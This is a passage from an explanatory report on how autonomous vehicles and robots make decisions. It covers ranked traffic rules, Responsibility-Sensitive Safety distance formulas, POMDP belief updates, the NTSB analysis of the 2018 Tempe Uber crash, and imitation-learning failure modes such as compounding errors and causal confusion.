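| Cross the line | none | 0 | 0.8 m | 5 s |

If the priorities run from left to right, the car will wait behind the van for as long as the van stays there, because waiting violates only the lowest rule. If the engineers move delay above the solid line, the car crosses, as most drivers would. But it will also cross a solid line to save one second behind a cyclist, because under a strict ranking any improvement on the higher rule outweighs any violation of the lower one. The engineers can fix this by counting only delay beyond a threshold that someone has to choose, such as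 60 seconds. The car then stays behind the cyclist and passes the van.

Engineers don't have to rank every pair of rules, and it is honest to leave two unranked when nobody has decided which takes priority. But if those two rules favour different outcomes, the outcomes are unranked too, and the planner needs another way to choose between them.

With a list of exceptions, engineers would have to foresee the broken-down van, the fallen tree and the badly parked lorry separately, but the same ranking covers all of them. Regulators can also read and dispute the priorities in the ranking. However, it cannot account for anything that no rule measures or that the software hasn't recorded. If a mechanic is hidden under the van, every option in the table scores the same for clearance as it would without him.

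### When the law asks for judgement

Some legal texts are deliberately incomplete. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea contain detailed rules about which vessel gives way and which lights vessels must show. Under Rule 2, obeying these rules does not excuse anyone who neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. Rule 2 also allows departures from the rules when they are necessary to avoid immediate danger.

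Programmers can write parts of ordinary practice as rules, such as requiring a vessel under way to keep clear of one at anchor. But such rules don't fully capture Rule 2, because the clause exists to cover whatever the written rules leave out. Even if a ship's software followed every steering rule, the ship's owner could still be at fault if a competent officer would have slowed down earlier on seeing a fishing fleet behave oddly. Courts decide afterwards what a competent officer would have done, often with the help of experienced mariners.

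The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. A rule based on appearance soon fails, because a person with a rifle may be a soldier or a police officer. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities, so whether the same person may be attacked can change within an hour, depending on what they are doing. In case of doubt, the person counts as a civilian, but the protocol does not specify how much doubt is enough. This default reflects a judgement that mistakenly attacking a civilian is worse than mistakenly sparing a combatant.

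In the opening observations of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, its report on military decision-making, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds rule-based tools more predictable and easier to explain than learned ones, but less useful for complex assessments that involve unknown variables nobody can encode. Learned tools have limits too, because opponents who behave deceptively can quickly make training data obsolete. The ICRC's central claim, however, is that people are legally required to judge whether a person or object is a lawful target, and cannot transfer responsibility for that judgement to a machine. A more accurate classifier would address the technical concern but would not affect this legal claim. The ICRC accepts software as an aid, provided that its users have the time and knowledge to challenge its output.

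### Where a partial list is enough

No list of conditions can be complete, but that alone does not make written rules unsuitable for machines that act among strangers. People don't have complete lists either, and they still act, for example when they cross a river in a rowboat. McCarthy presented the qualification problem as a reason for programs to jump to conclusions as people do, and he never suggested that programs should stop acting.

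How much a gap in a list of conditions matters depends on how the rule uses the list. A rule such as "keep your speed unless you see a pedestrian, a cyclist or a dog" fails whenever something else steps out. Luo and colleagues' rule of passing every parked vehicle at 4 m/s works without a list of what may be behind it. It protects equally against hitting a delivery robot or a child, provided that the brakes respond to anything solid. Rules of this second kind make trips slower, but a delay of a few seconds is often acceptable when an engineer cannot foresee the exceptions.

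Engineers can also narrow a system's operating domain, the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. In a fenced warehouse where every vehicle reports its position and nobody enters on foot, the absence of a record is much better evidence that nobody is there, because the operator controls what gets in, as the airline controls its flights. A short rule list may work well in such a place for years. Such control has limits, since R1's rules kept needing additions even though Digital decided which components existed. But people will use an incomplete list, as they did with R1, when it saves them work and a mistake leads only to a problem report.

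The boundary is itself a written condition, though, and has its own qualification problem. The warehouse is free of pedestrians unless someone props a gate open or a driver climbs down to look at a puncture. A car restricted to dry roads needs to detect a wet road before reaching it. For a bounded system to be safe, somebody has to detect most departures from the domain in time, and the system needs a tolerable response. Stopping is usually tolerable in a warehouse aisle but not on a level crossing or in front of a fire station, so "stop when in doubt" is also a default with exceptions.

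## How formal models represent other actors

A car's planner needs a description of what other actors might do. Pulling around a parked van, for example, is safe only if oncoming drivers leave room. Engineers can assume that others will do the worst thing physically possible, assume that they will stay within stated limits, or list the types of actor that might be present and give each a probability. Assuming the worst requires the least knowledge about other actors, but it restricts the planner most.

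### Assuming the worst

A worst-case planner avoids every place that another actor could physically reach. If people can walk at up to 1.4 m/s in any direction, someone the robot sees now could be anywhere within 1.4 metres of their current position after one second and within 2.8 metres after two. The planner looks for a path that stays outside these growing circles around each person.

This is easy with one person in an empty hall. But if people stand four metres apart in a regular grid, which is still sparse, every point on the floor is within 2.83 metres of somebody. The circles therefore cover the whole hall after slightly more than two seconds, and a planner that looks three seconds ahead finds no safe path. Standing still also fails this standard, because somebody could walk into the robot.

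Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. They were describing planners that used probabilities instead of hard limits, but the effect is similar. A standard forecast takes a person's current velocity and adds random acceleration at each time step. Without new measurements to correct the forecast, the region where the person might plausibly be keeps growing.

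Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better forecasts cannot be a sufficient remedy. His proof starts with a planner that is given everyone's exact future path. The planner scores each possible path for the robot by its length plus penalties for collisions. Because it treats the other paths as fixed, each extra person leaves less free floor, and the lowest available score grows without limit as more people enter. Uncertainty about their paths can only reduce the free floor further.

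This problem also arises in rooms that aren't crowded. If a few friends walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner with perfect forecasts goes around the whole group, although they would have moved apart to let it through. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

Trautman's planner therefore forecasts everybody's path together with the robot's. It starts with a separate forecast for each of them, then lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two come close to each other. The most probable combinations are then those in which people and robot make way for one another, and the robot follows its own path from the most probable one. Trautman compared several planners over 488 runs in a busy dining hall at Caltech. At densities near one person per square metre, the fullest version of his planner, which also models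 where people may be heading, did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that forecast each person independently behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

Relying on cooperation also carries a risk. Trautman rejects a simpler model in which everybody gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. A misjudgement at walking pace in a cafeteria usually causes no more than a bump.

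Mistakes are more dangerous on roads, but assuming the worst there would rule out almost all driving. Suppose a woman on the pavement is 1.5 metres from a car's path and can set off at 3 m/s, so that she could be in front of the car in half a second. Even at the 4 m/s of Luo and colleagues' rule, the car would travel 2 metres before it reacted and another metre while braking at 8 m/s², so it could hit her if she was less than 3 metres ahead when she moved. A car that had to exclude this possibility could not drive past anybody at a useful speed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives an example from the motorway. A car surrounded by others cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and the only way to avoid such positions altogether is "staying in the parking lot".

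### Assuming reasonable behaviour

The engineering association IEEE faced the same difficulty when it wrote a standard for self-driving cars. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) discusses whether engineers should consider that a pedestrian could suddenly jump sideways into the road, or only what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. Human drivers make this judgment without thinking whenever they drive at 13 m/s past people on a pavement, and engineers express it as numbers in a bounded model.

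Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the company Mobileye developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to turn the legal duty of care into numbers. The model starts from five common-sense rules, including "do not hit someone from behind" and a rule to be careful where visibility is limited. The first determines how far a car must stay behind the one ahead.

The German distance rule in the previous section came down to comparing two stopping distances, and RSS does the same with more pessimistic assumptions about the following car. Let that car travel at *v* and the leading car at *u*. When the leading car starts to brake, the following car may still be accelerating at *a*, and it continues to do so for a response time *t*. It covers *vt* + ½*at*² in that time and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, which takes up to (*v* + *at*)²/2*b*. The leading car brakes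 at a rate of at most *B* and covers at least *u*²/2*B* before it stops. The following car therefore needs:

safe distance = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because, in the model, *B* is larger than *b*. After the two cars reach equal speeds, the leading car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

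Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The following car may accelerate at 3 m/s² and will brake at 4 m/s² or harder, while the leading car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². During the response time the following car covers 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 m/s. Braking takes another 57.8 metres. The leading car needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is about 43 metres, or slightly more than two seconds of driving.

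If the leading car can in fact brake at 12 m/s², it stops in 16.7 metres, and the safe distance rises to about 51 metres. A car that keeps 43 metres has followed the rule, but the guarantee does not cover a leading car that brakes so hard. If the following car did no better than the model requires, it would hit the leading car at about 8 m/s.

The cars may still avoid a crash when the guarantee is broken. If the following car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 35 metres, with almost 25 metres to spare. The rule has a useful margin because its formula combines several pessimistic assumptions, and a real emergency will seldom match all of them. However, the size of that margin depends on circumstances that the rule does not control.

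The formula only describes a gap. To get a guarantee for a whole journey, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a rule that when the gap becomes too small, the car must, after the response time, brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. By the definition of the safe distance, the car cannot hit the one ahead while it does this. The same argument applies every time the gap becomes too small.

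The RSS rules are designed so that a car can deal with its neighbours one at a time. It works out the acceleration that each neighbour allows and obeys the lowest limit. This would stop working if the rules also told a car to speed up whenever another approached quickly from behind, because a car between two others might then have to brake and accelerate at once. RSS avoids this contradiction by making the car behind responsible for avoiding a rear-end collision.

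Oncoming traffic needs more cooperation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies RSS, which means using mathematical logic to prove that the model has a stated property. It has separate safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and cars driving towards each other, and in the second case the two drivers share responsibility for avoiding a collision. Suppose that our car pulls out around the van at 10 m/s and meets another car at the same speed. With the response time and acceleration used above, and both cars braking at 4 m/s², each needs about 22 metres to stop, so they have to start responding when they are 44 metres apart. If the other driver is looking at a phone and holds her speed, our car can stop in its 22 metres and she will still hit it. The guarantee therefore fails here if the other driver does not respond, whereas on the motorway it fails if another driver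 does something extreme.

Like the rule of passing every parked vehicle at 4 m/s, RSS can be applied without identifying what is ahead. It works behind any vehicle that doesn't reverse or brake harder than the assumed limit. But a mattress that falls off a lorry may stop faster than any car, so the engineers still have to consider what could be ahead.

If engineers assume no limit on how hard the leading car can brake, the safe distance in the example becomes 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the following car would then treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, because these determine what every driver, human or machine, may assume about the others.

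IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, specifies a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. Developers must consider these assumptions in their safety models, though road users on a particular street may not behave as assumed. According to IEEE (2022), the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee overall safety in all scenarios. A companion document offers methods for choosing the actual values used in the assumptions and, according to IEEE, for updating them as a scene unfolds. An amendment of May 2026 covers further scenarios and road users, according to IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Status Report* (2026).

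### Probabilities over types of actor

Limits on braking and acceleration do not help much when the car has to predict what a particular driver will do. Suppose the parked van leaves room for only one vehicle at a time, and a driver is approaching from the other side. She may wait for our car or take the gap herself. Both choices are legal and well within any reasonable limits, and the car cannot detect which she intends.

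A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical description of decisions in which some important facts are hidden. The engineers list the possible states of the world and the car's possible actions, then give the probability that each action will turn one state into another, the probability of each observation in each state, and a score for how bad each outcome is. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything that matters about the past. Here, the state includes the driver's type, "yields" or "asserts". The car can't observe the type, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possibility, and its policy maps that belief to an action.

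The car revises the belief with Bayes' rule. For each type, it multiplies the old probability by the likelihood, which is the probability that a driver of that type would do what this driver just did. It then divides each product by the sum of the products so the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the car starts with a probability of 0.8 for "yields" and 0.2 for "asserts", and the other driver accelerates. At this distance, yielding drivers accelerate with probability 0.1 and asserting drivers with probability 0.7. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.08 for "yields" and 0.14 for "asserts". The probability that she will assert herself therefore rises to 0.14/(0.08 + 0.14), or about 0.64. If she accelerates again and the likelihoods are the same, it rises to about 0.92.

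The result depends on the likelihoods as well as the observation. If yielding drivers accelerated with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the first acceleration would raise the probability of "asserts" only to 0.37, and the car would still predict that she would probably wait. Engineers need recordings of many drivers to estimate these likelihoods, and estimates from one town may be wrong in the next.

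A POMDP also assigns a value to gathering information. Suppose that waiting for the other driver delays the car by 5 seconds, and that meeting her in the gap and having to reverse delays it by 20. At the initial belief, going ahead causes an average delay of 0.2 × 20 = 4 seconds, so it is better than waiting. But the car could also slow down for a moment, which adds 1 second, and see what she does. With probability 0.22 she accelerates, and the car waits, which adds 5 seconds. With probability 0.78 she doesn't, the chance that she will assert herself falls to 0.077, and going ahead adds only 1.5 seconds on average. The average total delay is 1 + 1.1 + 1.2 = 3.3 seconds, so it is best to slow down and watch, and this follows from the model without an engineer having to write a rule for it.

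Trautman's planner also revises its expectations. It initially predicts that people will make room, but as the robot approaches someone who doesn't, the new evidence outweighs that prediction and the robot goes around.

Evidence can raise the probability of a possibility only if that probability starts above zero. If the engineers had given "asserts" a probability of zero, the first product would have been 0 × 0.7 = 0, and the car would have kept assigning a probability of 1 to the driver waiting, even after ten accelerations. Leaving a type off the list has the same effect as giving it zero. A planner whose list includes only ordinary drivers cannot infer that the driver beside it is trying to cause a crash, however clearly the other car's movements point to it.

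Engineers can add a catch-all type called "other", with a small probability and loose predictions. Suppose the car gives "yields" a probability of 0.99 and "other" 0.01, and that an actor of the "other" type accelerates half the time. After three accelerations, the probability of "other" is about 0.56, so the driver probably fits none of the listed types. The car still can't predict the driver's next move, because "other" makes no definite prediction. The planner then has to use limits like those of RSS or plan for the worst case, which at a narrow gap would mean stopping well short of it.

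### When the other actor is also guessing

The calculation above assumed that the driver's behaviour depends only on her type, but she is also watching the car. When it slows down to observe her, a driver who had meant to wait may conclude that it is letting her through, and accelerate. The car's figure of 0.1 for yielding drivers would then be much too low. The mistake is harmless here because the car waits while she goes. But if both slow down to watch, each may take the other's hesitation as an invitation to go, and both may set off together.

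To represent this, the car's model has to include what the driver believes about the car. Interactive POMDPs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi set out in 2005, add the other actor's beliefs and aims to the hidden state. The driver's beliefs may be about the car's beliefs, which may be about hers, and so on, so the modeller has to stop at some level. A level 0 actor treats everyone else as part of the environment, with fixed probabilities for how they move. A level 1 actor assumes that the others are at level 0 and works out what they will do. A level 2 actor assumes that the others are at level 1 or below.

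Each extra level multiplies the number of decision problems to solve. If the car considers ten possible models of the driver, each of those contains ten models of the car, and each of those contains ten models of the driver, the car has about a thousand problems to solve at the deepest level alone. People meeting at a parked van rarely seem to need many levels of reasoning, because a wave of the hand is usually enough.

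Nesting also makes it harder to ensure that the candidate models include the true one. If two identical cars, both reasoning at level 2, meet at the gap, each wrongly assumes that the other is at level 1 or below. Adding a level to both cars doesn't help, because each will still be one level above the highest that the other considers possible.

Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game who always choose the best response to their beliefs will eventually predict each other accurately if each gives some positive probability, the "grain of truth", to the strategy the other is really using. Nachbar showed a few years later that this condition is hard to satisfy in many repeated games, because when the players' beliefs are broad enough in a certain sense, their best responses can fall outside the strategies those beliefs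 cover. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a set of strategies in 2016 that contains the best responses to itself, but their construction relies on an idealised oracle that real computers can only approximate.

These theorems matter less for a car at a narrow gap, because they concern players who meet repeatedly, whereas the car meets this driver once, for a few seconds, and only has to predict whether she will slow down. A level 1 model may predict a level 2 driver correctly if both would wait in this situation. The theorems do give reason to doubt that a car with enough observations will always correct a bad model of the people around it. For example, two cars from the same manufacturer could meet every morning and hesitate each time, without either correcting its model of the other.

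### How hard the calculations are

Planning with hidden states is hard in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a POMDP with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with no limit on time and memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method that works for every such POMDP, and most researchers think none exists.

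The result concerns the hardest cases. On the usual assumptions, it rules out a general-purpose planner that is always both exact and fast, but some problems are still easy. The example with the oncoming driver had two types and three actions, and is small enough to solve on paper. Planners for larger problems use approximations, and engineers have computed collision-avoidance logic for aircraft from models of this kind.

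A common approximation in planning leaves out the benefit of gathering information, and this omission is easy to overlook. Trautman couldn't compute the best policy for his robot, because it would have to cover every possible sequence of observations. Like many engineers, he planned as if no more information would arrive, carried out the first part of the plan, and then planned again with the latest observations. At the parked van, a planner like this would compare going ahead (4 seconds) with waiting (5 seconds) and go ahead. It would count slowing down to watch as a one-second delay with no benefit, because the benefit comes entirely from using what the car learns. Engineers who want a simple planner to slow down and watch have to add that behaviour themselves, much as Luo and colleagues wrote a rule to slow down before every parked vehicle.

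Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that some planning problems with no time limit are undecidable, meaning no program can always determine whether any policy beats a given score. This has little practical effect on driving, because journeys end. Also, if the planner gives less weight to later events, a program with enough time can compute a policy as close to the best as required.

Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein showed that the difficulty rises to a class called NEXP when a designer has to write policies in advance for two or more machines that share a goal but see different things. This problem provably has no fast general method, whereas for PSPACE that is only widely believed. The result would matter to a company coordinating a fleet of delivery robots with no radio link between them. If the robots can share everything they see instantly and without penalty, the fleet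 becomes a single decision-maker with an ordinary POMDP. The result does not apply to a car that meets a stranger, because the designer writes only the car's policy, but the car still has to model what the stranger will do.

None of these results concerns a type that is missing from the model. A much faster computer would find a better policy for the listed types, but it would not add missing ones.

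A planner also has to make good use of its forecasts. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) tested several planners that combine forecasting and planning, giving them the usual forecasts, no forecasts, or the movements that the other road users would really make. The perfect forecasts did not improve driving. In one simulated scene, a planner drove into a pedestrian at a junction when it had her true path, but avoided her when it used its own inaccurate forecast. The paper concludes that such planners often fail to use the information they have about other road users, and that many of them do not generate good enough manoeuvres to choose from.

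They also note a drawback of models like Trautman's, in which everybody's movements serve a shared objective. Drivers in real traffic may not share one. The driver at the van, for example, wants to get home and has no stake in how long our car waits.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at about 20 m/s. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the woman was crossing where there was no marked crossing. The crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows in unusual detail how a system's model of other actors can go wrong.

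Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". As NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains, the software then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of its class and its previous positions. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary.

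Whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the earlier positions and started again. This is what it recorded about the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between stationary and along the left lane |
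| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, directly in its way |

During those seconds she was walking steadily across the road towards the SUV's lane. The sensors had detected her in good time, and the software could have worked out where she was going from her successive positions. But it discarded those positions each time it changed her classification. When it kept a classification long enough to use them, it combined them with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the road.

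The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software assigned goals only to pedestrians near a marked crossing. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only from their measured speed and direction, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB states that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

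Uber trained its vehicle operators to look out for such people, and several operators told investigators that they met them routinely. People in the company already knew about this kind of actor, but nobody had put that knowledge into the part of the software that needed it. The effect was like giving a type a probability of zero, because no amount of data about her movement could lead the software to predict that a person might be crossing there.

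A correct prediction could have saved her even 2.5 seconds before impact, when the SUV was still about 48 metres away. Uber's system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second, so at the speed it was travelling, the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop.

The software did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, when gentle braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had designed the system to delay braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. The system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it could brake hard only if that would still avoid the collision entirely. Since it would not, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left.

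This made safety depend heavily on the operator, who spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

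The SUV also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the SUV to below 10 mph in the other three. The system only had to detect that she was on a collision course, not work out her goal 5 seconds in advance.

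After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when it would only soften an impact, and kept Volvo's system switched on. It also added crossing outside a marked crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians, and stopped discarding an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. This is encouraging, but it should be expected, since Uber had just repaired a known fault. Of the two changes to prediction, keeping the earlier positions probably helps in more situations. The new goal only covers pedestrians who cross mid-block, but earlier positions can show that any object has been moving steadily towards the car's lane. An object that has done so for three seconds is likely to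 keep coming, however it is classified.

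## How decisions are learned from records and simulation

The main attraction of learning from data is that a policy can pick up habits nobody has written down as rules. Uber's developers had not programmed its software to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings, but recordings of careful drivers on the same roads would presumably have shown them slowing down for such people. A policy fitted to those recordings could have learned to do the same.

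### Fitting a policy to recordings

The simplest form of imitation learning for driving is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions. Engineers record the expert driving and split the recording into pairs, each containing what the expert observed at one moment and what the expert did next. One pair might contain a camera image of a parked van and a brake setting. The network predicts an action for each image, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average difference between the predicted and recorded actions. This is supervised learning, which engineers also use to train networks to label photographs, but here the labels are actions.

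A network can learn decisions from recordings without anyone listing the conditions for them. Recordings of the driver who didn't slow down for the van against the long wall include the difference in her speed. With enough similar examples, the network can learn to respond to the wall even if neither she nor the engineers ever thought of it as a reason.

Learning can also save engineers a lot of tuning. *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that gets through every scenario in a demanding simulator benchmark. PDM-Lite identifies the type of scenario and applies rules written for that type, but choosing the settings for different scenarios takes heavy manual work. Lim and colleagues are arguing for their own learned alternative, but the people who maintained XCON would recognize the problem.

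A cloned policy also copies unwanted habits. In *FlowDrive*, Wang, Taş and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on recordings of human drivers, who often broke the speed limit. The planner broke it too, so the researchers added a separate step that enforces the limit.

### Why small errors grow

A driving policy partly determines what it will see next, unlike an image classifier, whose error on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Suppose that every recorded driver passed the van with at least a metre to spare, and the network steers a few centimetres too close. The next image shows the van slightly nearer than the recordings do, so the next prediction is a little less reliable and the car may drift closer still. After a second or two, the car may be at a distance and angle from the van that no recorded driver reached, so the recordings contain no examples of how to recover.

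Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this can worsen performance. If a policy makes *T* decisions in a row, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and has an average error rate of ε in the situations the expert visits, its total cost can exceed the expert's by up to *T*²ε.

At ten decisions a second, *T* = 100 is ten seconds of driving. With ε = 0.001, the policy makes 0.1 mistakes on average in that time. If each mistake added only one step's cost and the policy then carried on as before, the average extra cost would be *T*ε, or 0.1. In the worst case, all of the risk falls on the first decision. The policy then has a 10% chance of going wrong immediately, after which it never recovers and incurs the full cost at all 100 steps. The average extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, a hundred times as much. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first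 figure but quadruples the second.

Ross and Bagnell found an example in which a policy performs as badly as the bound allows, so nobody can prove a smaller general bound from the same assumptions. Most driving errors are less drastic, since a car that drifts towards a van can usually steer away. But the policy must have learned to do this, and more recordings of the same kind may not help.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed this with a kart-racing game in which karts can fall off a floating track. Adding more laps by a human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In a second game, the expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. When the cloned policy ended up right against an obstacle, it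 often stayed there.

### Letting the learner drive

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers first train a policy on the expert's recordings, then let it drive and record the situations it gets into. The expert gives the right action for each situation. The engineers add these answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat. Each round adds situations caused by the learner's own mistakes, including those near the edge of the track. In the kart game, with about 1,000 images per round, the policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen.

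The guarantee also improves. Let ε now be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is at most *uT*ε. If a mistake takes no more than three steps to put right, the earlier figures give a maximum extra cost of 0.3 instead of 10. A kart that falls off is put back in the middle of the track, but if a mistake cannot be undone, as when a car hits someone, *u* can be as large as *T* and the guarantee is no better than before.

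DAgger is also demanding for the expert, who has to judge what they would have done in situations they didn't create, for example by choosing a steering angle while the car does something else. The half-trained policy also has to drive, which is harmless in a game but requires a test track or a very attentive safety driver in a real car. In a simulator, a program can serve as the expert and choose actions for as many situations as the engineers like. But its choices will only be good if its programmers considered the situations that a bad driver gets into. For example, a rule for passing a parked vehicle may be useless for a car that is already halfway onto the pavement.

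### When the bound is too high or too low

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that some of the quadratic growth comes from how training scores mistakes. The older analysis counts each decision as right or wrong. They used the logarithmic loss, which depends on the probability that the policy gave to the expert's actual action. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%, so it heavily penalizes a policy that gives the expert's action very little probability.

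With this loss, they proved that the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to *T*, without asking the expert again. The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. Under these conditions, they found that methods like DAgger bring no improvement in general. Foster and colleagues still think that asking the expert again probably helps in practice, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

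Steering raises a different problem, because a steering angle can take any value in a range. A network will almost never output the expert's exact angle, so guarantees that depend on matching the expert's actions don't apply. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors in this setting can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if a deviation grows by 5% at each decision, one centimetre becomes 1.3 metres after 100 decisions.

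This can happen even in a system where disturbances die away on their own. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in, and the corrections that steady one destabilise the other. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not be imitating either expert.

This result covers policies that respond smoothly to what they observe and always choose the same action for the same observation. In simulations of one such difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy, which draws its actions from a learned distribution, did better than plain cloning. Committing to four or eight actions at a time improved it further. They also proved that cloning works well if the expert's actions keep the system stable and the recordings are spread over enough different positions.

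These are worst cases, and policies can do much better on ordinary tasks. When Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walking robot, whose actions are also continuous, they found no loss of performance over longer walks. Engineers therefore can't tell from the length of a journey how far a particular policy will drift, so they have to let it drive and measure the results, as Luo and colleagues did with AutoVLA.

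### Right predictions for the wrong reason

A policy can also predict the recordings very well by using the wrong information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that show the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, that network fails to brake because the light comes on only after the car brakes. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to respond to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and it drives better. The paper calls this problem causal misidentification, though it is now better known as causal confusion.

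Real recordings contain subtler versions of this problem. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which one policy received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical policy did not. The policy with the history was better at predicting held-out recordings, but when driving, it covered only 54% of the other's distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the policy with the history also needed more than twice as many interventions.

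A policy trained on records of people's actions can predict most of them by copying the previous action, because people seldom change what they are doing from one moment to the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. If the car waits for 30 seconds and the recording contains ten decisions a second, a policy that repeats the previous action is right 299 times out of 300. Its one mistake is that it doesn't set off when the light turns green. When the policy drives the car itself, the previous action is its own, so the car stays stopped.

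Wen and colleagues looked for this in six simulated robot tasks. They measured how easily a small network could predict a policy's next action from its last nine actions alone. In every task, the cloned policies were more predictable than the experts they copied. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was nearly 40 times lower. The most repetitive policies tended to perform worst, and some copies of a running robot never started moving.

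A single image doesn't show how fast another vehicle is moving, so the policy needs past images, even though they let it copy the previous action. To prevent the copying without hiding those images, Wen and colleagues train a second network to predict the previous action from the policy network's internal signals, and train the policy network to make that prediction fail. They keep any information that the previous action shares with the next one, because the policy needs it.

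De Haan and colleagues try to find the true causes by experiment. In principle, somebody could switch on the dashboard light and see whether the driver brakes. There are too many possible sets of causes to train a network for each, so the researchers train one network that can act on any set. They then ask the expert about the situations in which the network's actions differ most from one set to another. This takes far fewer questions than DAgger, but like DAgger it needs an expert who can answer them or an environment in which to test the policies.

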